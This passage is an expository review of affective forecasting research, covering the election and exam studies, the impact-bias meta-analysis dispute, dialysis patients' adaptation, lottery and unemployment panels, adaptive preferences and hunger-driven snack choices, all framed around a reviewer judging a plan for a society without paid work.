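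Filling in such a diary is harder for a redesigned society. The Virginia students could do it because the game would leave their Monday as it was, with the same classes and friends. The reviewer of the plan in which machines do all the paid work could not simply list her present Monday, because the plan would eliminate her commute, two meetings and lunch with a colleague. Meals, a bad back and an argument with her sister would remain, and remembering these might make her forecast less extreme. She would have to work out how residents spend the other hours, and any mistake about that would make her forecast less accurate.

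She would also have less reason to assume that a milder forecast is a better one. Schkade and Kahneman began their research to learn how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations, and the Electric Power Research Institute, the electricity industry's research body, paid for it. They suspect that people will exaggerate how much global warming would affect happiness. Their survey supports this for warmer or colder weather alone. But a climate that ruins harvests would also affect people's work, income and safety, which the students rated among the most important parts of life. A plan that ends paid work would affect these parts of life too. Its effects could be large, and a reviewer who moderated her forecast out of habit could make it less accurate.

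## An election and an exam: how much of the error comes from the question asked

Researchers asked the football fans and the assistant professors to predict how happy they would be "in general", but Levine and colleagues suspect that many people in such studies answer a different question. A fan who has just imagined his team losing may take "In general, how happy will you feel?" to mean "How happy will you feel about the loss?" After the game, the researchers ask how happy he is in general without mentioning football, so he reports on his life as a whole. The two answers would differ even if he had predicted his feelings about the loss perfectly.

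Misreading the question differs from focalism, in which someone understands that the question is about her general happiness but wrongly expects one event to dominate it. Someone who misreads the question may give a good answer to a different question from the one intended.

### Obama's victory

Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, students in California, Texas and Washington, DC predicted how happy they would feel, from 1 to 9, in the days after a win by Barack Obama. Levine and colleagues randomly assigned each student either a general question about their happiness or one about their happiness with Obama's victory. One to three days after the election, the researchers randomly assigned the two questions again, and the students rated their present feelings. The analysis covered 238 Obama supporters and 156 supporters of his opponent, John McCain.

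The wording of the question made almost no difference to students' predictions, but it mattered a great deal when they later reported their feelings. Obama supporters predicted 7.43 for their happiness in general and 7.50 for their happiness about the victory, and McCain supporters predicted 3.01 and 3.06. Students who later reported how they felt in general had more moderate feelings than they had predicted, by about half a standard deviation for Obama supporters and 1.44 standard deviations for McCain supporters. Among students who reported how they felt about the victory, McCain supporters were about as unhappy as they had predicted, and Obama supporters were slightly happier.

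The correlation between predicted and reported feelings was 0.89 when people reported how they felt about the victory, and 0.30 when they reported how they felt in general. The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks because it pools both candidates' supporters. Predicting that Obama's supporters would be pleased and McCain's would not could produce a high correlation without capturing any differences within each group.

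To find out how people read the question, the researchers asked 200 other students to imagine their candidate winning in 2012. Of the 99 who answered the general question, 75 percent then said they had taken it to mean how happy they would feel when the result came to mind, rather than for most of the day. These students predicted more happiness (7.74) than those who had read the question correctly (7.04). A few people may have chosen that interpretation because it repeated more words from the original question.

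### A worse grade than expected

In the exam study, 181 psychology students made predictions two weeks before a midterm. Half answered only the usual general question. The other half first said how happy they would feel about their grade and whether it would affect their overall mood, so they had little reason to think that the general question was also about the grade.

Sixty percent of the students expected a grade in the A range, but only 18 percent got one. The table covers the 140 students who did worse than they had expected.

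| Question | Students | Predicted | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In general, asked the usual way | 72 | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| In general, after the two extra questions | 68 | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| About the grade | the same 68 | 4.34 | 4.04 |

The two extra questions cut the error from 1.94 points to 0.63. Predictions of how students would feel about the grade itself were right on average, but not especially good at showing who would feel worst. Their correlation with the later reports was only 0.31, perhaps because "lower than expected" covered everything from a near miss to a fail.

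It is less clear whether the extra questions worked by correcting a misreading. In a follow-up with 163 students, they reduced the share who misread the general question from 63 to 39 percent, and raised the happiness that students predicted after a bad grade from 3.48 to 4.94. But in the researchers' analysis, the drop in misreading accounted for only about 0.14 points of that 1.46-point increase. The two multiple-choice items used to check how students understood the question may have measured this poorly. The extra questions may also have made students consider, for the first time, whether one grade would spoil their week.

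Levine and colleagues also reran the space-station experiment from the research on focalism. People who expected to think about the accident a lot made more extreme forecasts, as did people who misread the question, and neither effect explained the other. Filling in a diary of an ordinary day raised the share who read the question correctly from 56 to 68 percent, so the diary may have made forecasts less extreme partly by clarifying the question.

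### The dispute over the earlier studies

If the question causes much of the error, studies that ask about the event itself should find smaller errors. Levine and colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They sorted the studies by whether the later question mentioned the event and whether it was asked immediately after the event. The figures are overestimates in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

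| Later question | Average overestimate |
| --- | --- |
| In general, after a delay | 0.80 |
| In general, immediately | 0.16 |
| About the event, after a delay | 0.37 |
| About the event, immediately | −0.01 |

Only the first figure differed significantly from zero. The tenure and football studies belong to that group.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). They argued that the meta-analysis left out many studies that contradicted its claim, classified studies badly, combined conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered each point in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They said that the missing studies fell outside their search criteria and that Wilson and Gilbert had proposed no criteria of their own.

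The dispute over classification was about what counts as a delay. The meta-analysis treated a report as delayed if even two minutes or a few unrelated questions came before it, and Wilson and Gilbert objected that people would still be thinking about the event. Levine and colleagues tested the effect of such short delays. Ninety-four people read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article. Those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, not significantly lower than the average prediction. Those who first answered questions such as how well written the article was averaged 3.41, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93.

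The coding had a purpose, since feelings about a stranger's tragedy evidently fade within minutes. But it also put some results in the "delayed" group that fit poorly there, such as those from the staged job rejection. Moments after reading their letters, the women felt much less bad than they had predicted, although they had hardly had time to stop thinking about the rejection.

The other two objections changed the numbers more. Excluding experiments that had deliberately tried to reduce the impact bias raises the figure for delayed questions about the event from 0.37 to 0.53 and makes it significant. Wilson and Gilbert also recoded several studies that had asked about the event immediately, including one of a spring-break holiday. They counted overestimates of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings during the holiday as impact bias, where the original analysis had found no overall effect.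 Levine and colleagues complain that Wilson and Gilbert treated no other event as both good and bad. The recoding raises the average for immediate questions about the event from −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies.

With Wilson and Gilbert's recoding, delayed general questions still produce a significantly larger error than immediate questions about the event (p = 0.03), so that part of the original claim stands. The meta-analysis cannot settle whether people also overestimate how they will feel while thinking about the event. The two groups of studies that asked about the event contain only seven studies each, so the answer depends on how a few of them are coded.

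Wilson and Gilbert also objected that misreading the question may just be a form of focalism. People who expect an event to affect them strongly would think about it more, and so assume the question is about it. The data give this little support. Students who cared more about the election were not significantly more likely to misread the question. In the exam study, students who answered the extra questions expected to think about their grade as often as the others did.

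### How strong, how often and how much of the day

Levine and colleagues suggested that people foresee how strongly they will feel when an event comes to mind, but overestimate how often they will feel that way and for how long. One reason might be that people base these predictions on memories of past emotions, and remember an emotion's peak better than its duration.

Lench, Levine and colleagues (2019) tested this in *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* by asking about each separately. They followed 643 students through an exam and 706 Americans through the 2016 presidential election, and posted their hypotheses before collecting the data. The table gives the average overestimate. The election figures are averaged across two times, the week of the result and a date three weeks later.

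| What people predicted | Exam | Election |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happiness, anger or fear "in general" | 2.02 | 1.62 |
| Strength of feeling about the event | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| How often they would have that feeling | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Effect on mood | 0.55 | 1.25 |

Most of these scales ran from 1 to 9. For the last two election questions, each point represented a tenth of the day, so people overestimated by about 14 percentage points how much of the day they would have feelings about Donald Trump's victory. Their overestimate of the victory's effect on mood grew from 0.84 in the first week to 1.76 three weeks later. That fits the earlier finding that people underestimate how well they will cope.

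This is the best evidence that people predict the strength of a feeling well, but it has limits. The average error was 0.04, but the errors had a standard deviation of 1.78, which means many people predicted too high or too low. Students slightly overestimated the strength of their feelings about the exam, and that error was only just significantly smaller than the one for mood (p = 0.049). The election analysis also left out 313 people who disliked both outcomes. Lench and Levine had proposed the idea themselves, so a test by another group would strengthen the evidence.

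### When people underestimate

People sometimes underestimate how strongly they will feel. Levine and colleagues mention widows and widowers who grieved more than they had expected around the anniversary of the death. In *Impact bias or underestimation?* (2017), Eva Buechel, Jiao Zhang and Carey Morewedge try to explain why forecasts are too high in some cases and too low in others. They argue that forecasters pay more attention to an event's specifications, such as its duration, size, likelihood and nearness, than people living through it do.

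In an invented example, a forecaster predicts how people would feel during two power cuts, one lasting an hour and the other a week. She has little to go on but the length, so she predicts mild annoyance for the first and misery for the second. If people sitting in the dark mostly notice in either case that it is dark and the kettle does not work, she will underestimate how bad the short cut feels and overestimate how bad the long one feels. The same habit of judging by length could therefore produce both errors.

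Some of the experimental support comes from six experiments on probability in *More Intense Experiences, Less Intense Forecasts* (Buechel, Zhang and colleagues, 2013). Forecasters expected the odds of an outcome, such as winning a gamble, to affect people's feelings more than the odds actually did. The gap disappeared when the researchers distracted forecasters from the odds, or reminded people of the odds when they experienced the outcome. It shrank when the outcome was more emotionally intense. This suggests, as Buechel and colleagues argue, that attention causes the gap.

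A written plan is mostly specifications. A reviewer who reads that a change will affect four million people for thirty years could give those figures more weight than any resident would, though none of these experiments used anything like a plan.

### Tomorrow, next week and the worst part of the day

*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, by Ella Moeck and colleagues, covers more ordinary days than those of elections and exams. It also lets us compare absolute and relative accuracy in the same people.

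Mathieu and Gosling's reanalysis found that people's forecasts were better on relative than on absolute accuracy, but their relative accuracy was still low. Across its 16 studies, the average correlation between forecast and later feeling was 0.28, according to Levine and colleagues. If forecasts and feelings both follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of people, the one who forecast the worse reaction would have the worse reaction about 59 percent of the time. An HIV clinic that used clients' forecasts to choose who gets extra support would do somewhat better than if it chose at random.

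In Moeck's first study, 209 adults in Australia answered nine short questionnaires a day for a week. Each time, they rated from 0 to 100 how peaceful, relaxed, excited, enthusiastic, sad, dull, anxious and irritated they felt. Every evening they also rated the day as a whole and forecast the next one. In the table, a positive error means people expected to feel the emotion more strongly than they did.

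| Forecast | Against momentary reports | Against later recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleasant feelings, next day | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Unpleasant feelings, next day | +5.7 | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Pleasant feelings, next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (not significant) |
| Unpleasant feelings, next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

Most of these errors are small, but people overestimated their unpleasant feelings over the next week by about two-thirds. They forecast an average of 39.7 and reported 23.7 in the moment. At the end of the week they recalled an average of 31.6, about halfway between the two. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts resemble recollections because people draw on memory for both. If so, studies that compare forecasts with recollections will overestimate how accurate the forecasts are.

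Next-day forecasts tracked real differences between days. When people forecast ten more points of pleasant feeling than usual, they later recalled about three more. Their forecasts varied from day to day about as much as their feelings did, so the error came more from often picking the wrong days than from exaggerating the differences. The forecasts were much better at predicting differences between people. Someone who generally forecast ten more points than others tended to report eight or nine more.

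Forecasts for the week were less consistent, predicting the average of the momentary reports but not what people recalled at the end. Moeck and colleagues think this may be because a programming error cut the number of people with end-of-week ratings to 157. But for unpleasant feelings the relationship fell from 0.40 to −0.01, which is a large drop to attribute to a smaller sample. The researchers also added the analyses of absolute accuracy after registering their plan.

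In the second study, 69 people, a mix of local college students and Stanford alumni, named the thing they were least looking forward to each morning for two weeks. They forecast how it would make them feel on a scale from 1 to 5, and in the evening they reported how they had felt. On average they overestimated unpleasant feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated pleasant ones by 0.15. The errors for boredom and anxiety were about twice as large, while forecasts of sadness and disgust were accurate. People also predicted fairly well which events would be worse than usual.

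They managed this even though about a quarter of the evening reports described an event that had not gone at all as expected. However, the events were mild, which left little room for a large error. Unpleasant feelings averaged 1.71 on a scale where 1 meant none. Measured from the bottom of the scale, people expected roughly a fifth more unpleasant feeling than they reported. They also made their forecasts only hours ahead, about situations that most of them had probably been in before.

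### How large the bias is

After a single notable event, such as an election or a bad grade, people overestimate the change in their general happiness by around 0.8 of a standard deviation, or one to two points out of nine. Some of this error comes from how researchers word their questions. In the exam study, adding two questions removed about two-thirds of the error, but no other result here shows that the reduction would be as large in other settings. For feelings about the event itself, estimates of the error range from zero to half a standard deviation, and those from studies designed to measure it are mostly near the lower end. On ordinary days the errors are usually a few points out of 100, except that people expect considerably more unpleasantness in the coming week than they report as it happens.

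Whether general mood or the strength of a reaction matters more depends on what the forecast is for. Levine and colleagues point out that parents who lost a child years ago may seldom feel extreme distress and may be about as happy in general as before. That is no reason for them to worry less about their other children's safety. For a reviewer, though, the residents' mood through an ordinary day is surely a large part of the question, and people predict that less well than the strength of a reaction.

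She could also misread the question. If someone describes the end of paid work and then asks how happy she would be in that region, she may answer how she would feel about losing her profession. But the gap between that feeling and her general mood might be smaller than it was for the students, because having no job to go to would remind her of the change every morning, while they could forget their grade by the weekend.

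## Life on dialysis: predicting and valuing a permanently changed life

Someone whose kidneys have failed has to go to a dialysis centre three times a week and spend about three hours each time attached to a machine that filters her blood. Between sessions she keeps to a strict diet and drinks very little. If reminders of a change keep people unhappy about it, this routine should keep her unhappy for years.

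Healthy people seem to expect life on dialysis to be worse than patients say it is. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites a 1978 study in which dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed that a patient's would be 0.39. Researchers have found similar gaps for other serious conditions, but they disagree about the cause. Healthy people may overlook adaptation, the fading of a feeling as a changed circumstance becomes normal. But patients may also exaggerate how well they are, perhaps to avoid seeming like complainers, or because they remember their good moments better than their bad ones. In that case, healthy people's lower estimates would be right about patients' daily lives.

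### A week of moods

Riis and colleagues recorded moods as they occurred to avoid relying on memory. They recruited 49 patients from dialysis centres around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and matched each with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a palm-sized computer that beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute period of the day, or each two-hour period for the first seven pairs. After the beep, participants rated the mood they had been in just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average, and healthy participants 43 times.

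Before and after that week, both groups also estimated what percentage of their time they spent in each of the five moods on the scale. At the end, they read a description of a dialysis patient's life and estimated the same percentages for themselves in that position. The researchers told most of the healthy participants to imagine that they had been on dialysis for at least a year, so the question was about life after the first shock. Patients also estimated what their moods would have been if they had never had kidney trouble. The table converts all the percentages to averages on the mood scale.

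| | Patients | Healthy people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Typical week, estimated beforehand | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| The same week, recalled at the end | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Typical week, estimated at the end | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined life without kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

Patients' average mood was pleasant and not significantly different from that of the healthy participants (the difference was 0.13 points). Healthy people expected their average mood on dialysis to be unpleasant, so they were wrong even about valence, which people usually predict correctly.

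With only 49 pairs, the study cannot rule out a difference in mood. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from patients being very slightly happier to being about 0.3 points less happy. But the healthy participants expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.05 points, from 0.67 to −0.38. Even if the true difference is 0.3 points, the drop they predicted was more than three times as large.

Participants are unlikely to have thought they were being asked how they would feel about kidney disease, because they had to estimate how a week would divide among five moods. Focalism could still have contributed, since they had just read about dialysis, but Riis and colleagues cite two earlier studies that make it a less plausible explanation for errors in predictions about illness. Immune neglect is another possible explanation, which the study did not test.

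On average, the patients recalled their moods that week exactly right rather than exaggerating how good they were. Healthy people remembered their own moods as worse than they had been, but only by around 0.2 points, so a general tendency to underrate moods probably explains little of their error of more than one point about life on dialysis. Patients' memories may be less reliable for symptoms. *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients* (2020) compared questionnaires with momentary reports and concludes that looking back may lead patients to overestimate their fatigue, which would make their lives sound worse than they are.

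Dialysis patients overestimated how good their mood would be if they had never been ill. They predicted an average of 1.16, far above the 0.83 that healthy people reported. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients imagined the joy of getting well and mistook it for a healthy person's ordinary mood. Still, the gap they expected between health and dialysis was about half as large as the one healthy people expected.

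Only 35 percent of eligible patients agreed to join, so those who took part may have been unusually cheerful. However, many of those who declined answered a short questionnaire about their typical mood, and they averaged 0.74, much like the participants. Patients also reported being no more tired than healthy people (both groups averaged 2.1 out of 6). This is more puzzling, because Abdel-Kader, Jhamb and colleagues (2014), in *Ecological momentary assessment of fatigue, sleepiness, and exhaustion in ESKD*, write that many dialysis patients have significant sleepiness and fatigue. Either the Michigan patients were in better shape than most, or they meant something different by "tired". There is little other momentary evidence to check this against, as Henry and colleagues later knew of only these two published studies that had sampled dialysis patients' experiences in this way.

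### How far people adapt

The dialysis results fit an older theory that each person has a set point, a level of happiness they return to after good or bad luck. The most famous evidence for it is Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman's *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), which compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 people who had not won and 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the people who had not won, and they took less pleasure in everyday events. Brickman and his co-authors suggested this was because ordinary pleasures seem dull after the thrill of winning, and because people get used to the new pleasures that money buys.

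The accident victims in this study were less happy than the comparison group, though the difference was smaller than one might guess. The study cannot show that anyone returned to an earlier level of happiness, although people often remember it as proof that neither fortune nor disaster matters for long. It was cross-sectional, comparing different people at one time, and nobody had measured the winners' happiness before they won or the victims' before their accidents. With only 22 people in each group, a study also has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, at about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

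Replication Index (2026) objects that the theory cannot explain why some people find lasting happiness, such as couples who have lived happily together for 50 years. A defender could reply that these people were cheerful before they met. Panel studies can test that reply because they survey the same people year after year, and so record how satisfied people were before the event.

The psychologist Richard Lucas and his colleagues used such a panel in *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction*, which covers more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. People's life satisfaction fell sharply when they lost their jobs and then partly recovered, but on average it did not return to its former level even after they found work again. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly to a new spell as people who had not, so experience had apparently not made unemployment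 easier to bear.

Disability has lasting effects too, though researchers disagree about how much people recover. Lucas (2007), in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being*, used two large panels and found no adaptation in life satisfaction. Oswald and Powdthavee (2008), in *Does happiness adapt?*, analysed one of the same data sets with a different statistical model and estimated that people adapt by 30 to 50 percent, depending on how severe the disability is. They call these calculations illustrative. The exact percentage deserves little trust because the two papers reached different answers from data they shared, but neither found full adaptation.

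People seem to get used to marriage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*, Lucas found that life satisfaction peaks around the wedding and returns to its earlier level within a couple of years. However, he concludes that "adaptation is not inevitable".

These findings conflict with the dialysis study less than they seem to. Riis and colleagues also asked their participants to rate their life satisfaction on a scale from −3 to 3, and patients scored 0.2 points lower than healthy people. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 49 pairs could easily have missed a real difference of that size, even if a study of thousands could detect it.

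Sweden's lotteries provided a much better test of the effects of good fortune. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 players between 5 and 22 years after a draw. They compared players only within groups where chance alone determined how much each person won, and they published their analysis plan before seeing the answers. Their letter to the players did not mention lotteries, so it gave them no reason to think about the prize when judging their lives.

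Players' life satisfaction was 0.037 standard deviations higher for every $100,000 they had won after tax. The effect was as large for players who had won long ago as for more recent winners. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller, and Lindqvist and colleagues could not distinguish them from zero. Better finances seem to account for much of the rise in life satisfaction. The survey reached nobody in the first five years after a win, so it cannot rule out an early thrill that had already faded.

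The Swedish results also show that Brickman's sample of 22 winners was too small to detect much. At 0.037 standard deviations per $100,000, a prize would have to be worth about $2.3 million for his study to be likely to detect its effect. That calculation extrapolates well beyond most of the Swedish prizes, but it makes the early finding of "no happier" much less surprising. Brickman asked about happiness, for which the Swedish effects are smaller, so the two studies do not really conflict.

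The evidence on unemployment is worrying for the reviewer whose region will have no paid work. But the unemployed Germans lived among people with jobs, which may be quite different from living where nobody has one.

### Forecasts made after the event

These panel results show how much people adapt, but not whether they expect to. The German panel also includes predictions. Every year from 1991 to 2004, participants rated how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. Odermatt and Stutzer (2019), in *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, compared the predictions people made in their first interview after a major event with the satisfaction they reported five years later. Neither question mentioned the event, which addresses Levine and colleagues' criticism of earlier studies.

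Odermatt and Stutzer measured predicted and actual satisfaction as changes from the person's own level more than three years before the event, and adjusted for age. The error is the predicted change minus the actual change five years later. Subtracting actual from predicted satisfaction directly would have been misleading, because young people tend to be too optimistic about their future satisfaction and older people too pessimistic, whatever happens to them.

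The figures in the table come from the 2017 version of the paper. "Job loss" includes all newly unemployed people, while "plant closure" includes only those who lost their jobs because their workplace shut down.

| Event | Satisfaction in the first year | Forecast for five years later | Actual five years later | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death of spouse | −1.24 | −0.62 | +0.02 | −0.63 |
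| Job loss | −0.82 | −0.38 | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Plant closure | −1.08 | −0.63 | −0.14 | −0.49 |
| Disability | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Marriage | +0.35 | +0.20 | +0.07 | +0.13 |
| Separation | −0.60 | +0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Divorce | −0.27 | +0.10 | −0.04 | +0.14 |

People were too pessimistic after being widowed, losing a job or becoming disabled, and somewhat too optimistic after marrying. The errors for disability and marriage were only marginally significant. The error for marriage also shrank to about a third of its size when Odermatt and Stutzer restricted the sample to people who gave both a forecast and a later report. People showed no consistent error after a separation or divorce. Those who had just separated were much less satisfied than before, but correctly expected to recover.

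Widowed people expected some recovery too, but they underestimated it. Their satisfaction rose by 1.26 points between the first year and the sixth, and they had foreseen about half of that rise. People foresaw a little under half of their recovery after a disability, and about two-thirds after losing a job.

The results for plant closures address the worry that gloomy people are more likely to lose their jobs, because cheerful workers lose theirs too when a factory closes. The error was more than twice as large for people who lost their jobs this way, though there were only 358 of them.

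A forecast can also go wrong because circumstances change. A widow may underestimate her chance of meeting someone new and still judge correctly how she would feel alone. Odermatt and Stutzer therefore looked separately at people whose situation stayed the same for at least five years. Those who remained widowed had been just as wrong (−0.63), and those who remained disabled had been, if anything, more wrong (−0.32). Their pessimism cannot have come from expecting a worse situation than they got, so it more likely came from failing to foresee that they would adapt. By contrast, people who stayed unemployed did not recover their satisfaction and had been slightly too hopeful, although there were too few of them for a firm result. The pessimism among newly unemployed people in general therefore seems to come from those who later found work.

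The order of the questions may have influenced the forecasts, because people rated their present satisfaction just before predicting their future satisfaction and may have stayed close to the first number. Forecasts after separation were accurate, which suggests that question order is not the full explanation. A recently widowed person may also feel uncomfortable telling an interviewer that she expects to be happier in five years, which could explain part of the largest error in the table.

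All these people had lived with their new situation for up to a year when they made their forecasts. A reviewer of an untried society would be closer to the position of the healthy people in Michigan, who had never been on dialysis.

Drawing on the study, the University of Basel's *Happiness research* (2019) warns that people risk misjudging their future most when they have to trade material goods against social circumstances, because they get used to material goods more easily. A plan that offers higher incomes but fewer colleagues involves this trade. The Swedish lottery complicates the advice, because winners' greater satisfaction did not wear off. Perhaps people get used to a new car but continue to benefit from having money in the bank.

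### Whether the ratings still mean the same thing

All this evidence depends on people using a rating scale in the same way before and after their lives change. Suppose a woman on dialysis spends a quiet evening at home without nausea. Before her kidneys failed, she would have called it "slightly pleasant". Now that she has known much worse evenings, she calls it "very pleasant". Her rating has risen, but the evening may feel no better than it would have before. If many patients shift their ratings this way, healthy people could be right that life on dialysis feels worse, even though patients and healthy people give nearly equal ratings.

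Riis and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but they doubt it. In earlier research by members of the group, the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings grew when the points on the scale were clearly defined. If vague labels had caused the gap, it should have shrunk. The gap also remained when they used scales that people cannot readjust to their own standards.

The Michigan patients' ratings of their own health give another reason for doubt. On a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), the patients averaged 3.8, compared with 2.2 for the healthy participants who answered the question, so they had plainly not lowered their standards for everything. But this is only weak evidence, because a person may judge her health against other people's and her mood against her own recent past.

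Odermatt and Stutzer tested whether people's standards change, using the German panel, which also asked people how satisfied they had been a year earlier. Someone who rates this year and last year in the same interview presumably applies one standard to both. If a widow's standards have fallen since last year, she should now give that year a higher rating than she gave it at the time. They found no significant difference after the death of a spouse or the loss of a job. However, faulty memory could have hidden a change in standards. The test also could not be used for disability, the event in the panel that most resembles kidney failure, because the people with usable data had not adapted.

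So changed standards probably don't explain most of the gap between patients and outsiders, but nobody has excluded them for dialysis in particular.

### Whose rating should count

Even perfectly accurate ratings would leave public bodies with the problem of whose to use. Health economists often score each year of life from 0 (no better than being dead) to 1 (full health), and compare treatments by how many quality-weighted years they add. The two scores from 1978 would give these values:

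| | With patients' score (0.56) | With healthy people's score (0.39) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeping someone alive on dialysis for a year | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Giving a patient a year of full health instead | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Accepting dialysis patients' own high ratings of their quality of life makes it look more worthwhile to keep people alive on dialysis, but less worthwhile to spend money on preventing or curing kidney disease.

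The case for using patients' ratings anyway is that patients know what the life is like, while outsiders demonstrably misjudge it. Riis and colleagues write that someone with a bowel disease may refuse a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel into a bag outside the body, because she overestimates how miserable she would be with one. Policymakers, they add, may fund programmes that hardly affect people's moods and neglect others that would prevent misery. They suggest that attention to mood might change the priority given to paraplegia and depression, presumably in favour of depression, since low mood is a large part of the illness.

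But people also adapt to conditions that nobody should have to accept. The political theorist Jon Elster explored this in his book Sour Grapes (1983), named after the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Philosophers call wishes that have shrunk in this way adaptive preferences. Elster argues that if people are satisfied only because they have stopped wanting what they can't have, their satisfaction is a poor reason to leave things as they are. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about poverty. Someone who has been poor or oppressed all her life may learn to want little and enjoy small comforts, so a happiness survey would greatly understate her deprivation.

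In Women and Human Development (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable supply of clean water. They had not thought of their situation as wrong until a government programme encouraged them to discuss it. Nussbaum would judge a society by what its members are able to do and be, including whether they can eat properly and take part in politics, and not only by how satisfied they are.

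The dialysis patients do not fit the fable very well. The fox decides that the grapes he cannot reach are not worth having, but the patients apparently still wanted to be healthy even though their moods had adapted. They rated their health as poor and believed they would be happier without the disease. Sen's concern about surveys still applies, because a survey that measured only mood would record almost no loss from kidney failure.

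George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel, who both worked on the dialysis study, took up that problem in a 2008 article on adaptation and public policy. They argue that people care about more than their moods, so a government that relied only on measured feelings would put too little value on preventing conditions to which people adapt. They recommend using both measured feelings and outsiders' predictions, since the predictions alone contain known errors. A patient who can never travel far from a clinic has lost something, even if she is cheerful on most days. The 1978 scores give Loewenstein and Ubel's argument some support. Patients rated their own quality of life at 0.56, well short of full health, even though later patients' moods were nearly normal. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were different patients, decades apart.

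The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to dismissing what disabled people say about their own lives as adaptive preferences. Many disabled people say they value their lives as they are and would not want to be different. Barnes argues that a critic who calls this an adaptive preference must already assume that being disabled is worse, which is the point in dispute. By the same reasoning, someone could dismiss a gay man's contentment by assuming that he would be better off straight. In The Minority Body (2016), she argues that physical disability does not in itself make people worse off overall, though it can make some things harder, and the way others treat disabled people often harms them.

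Barnes's reply leaves room to discount contentment as evidence, but only for a reason that doesn't assume the conclusion. Nussbaum has such a reason in her example, because malnutrition damages a woman's body whether or not she minds it. The evidence from dialysis patients is mixed, since they report good moods but also say that they would rather not have the disease.

A reviewer would face the same dispute if the plan for her region came with a forecast that residents will be as content in thirty years as people are today. The dialysis study gives her a reason not to reject the plan just because she cannot imagine being content there. Elster and Sen would want to know how the residents came to be content, especially whether they know of other ways to live. Those born after the change would have no earlier life to compare theirs with. If residents are free to go back to the old way of life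 and few do, their contentment is much better evidence for the plan than if nobody could leave.

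## Shopping while hungry: predicting from the state one is in

The healthy people in the dialysis study had to guess at a condition they had never experienced, but people also make mistakes about hunger, which everyone has felt. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) used free snacks to show that people who have just eaten misjudge what they will want when they are hungry again.

The researchers visited banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam and offered to bring employees a snack at a set time a week later. The choices were fruit, which a separate group had rated healthy, and crisps, nuts and chocolate bars, which that group had rated unhealthy. Some employees chose just after lunch, and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Half of the employees in each of these two groups would get their snack after lunch, and the other half late in the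 afternoon. When the researchers came back, they let everyone choose again without mentioning the first choice.

The table shows how many of the 50 people in each group chose an unhealthy snack. The last column is worked out from the number who switched.

| State at first choice | State when the snack arrives | Chosen a week ahead | Chosen on the day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
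| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 42% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

(The paper's own counts imply 54 and 44 percent for the two middle groups, a difference too small to matter.)

People allowed for how hungry they would be when the snack arrived. Those who had just eaten chose unhealthy snacks 30 points more often for a late afternoon than for after lunch. But their present hunger also affected the choice, even though it would have passed by the time the snack arrived a week later. Being hungry when choosing raised the share of unhealthy choices by 22 points for late-afternoon snacks and 16 points for after-lunch snacks.

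The switch to unhealthy snacks on the day has a different cause. Even people who were hungry both times, and so knew how hunger felt, chose more chocolate and crisps once they could eat them immediately. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give immediate pleasure. In their example, a healthy option is worth 25 when eaten and 200 later, while an unhealthy one is worth 100 when eaten and 100 later. Someone who halves the value of anything that isn't immediate will prefer the unhealthy option on the day, by 150 to 125. A week ahead, she halves all the values and prefers the healthy one, by 112.5 to 100. She could predict her feelings exactly and still change her mind, so a change of mind doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong.

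The study measured choices, not predicted feelings, and the researchers inferred hunger from the time of day. People are also more tired late in the afternoon, which might make chocolate more appealing even if they aren't hungry.

### From calm to aroused and back

The economist George Loewenstein attributes such results to visceral states, including hunger, thirst, pain, fear, craving and sexual arousal. These states strongly affect what people want, and they can come or go within minutes. People in one state find it hard to imagine wanting what they would want in another, and the resulting misjudgement is called an empathy gap.

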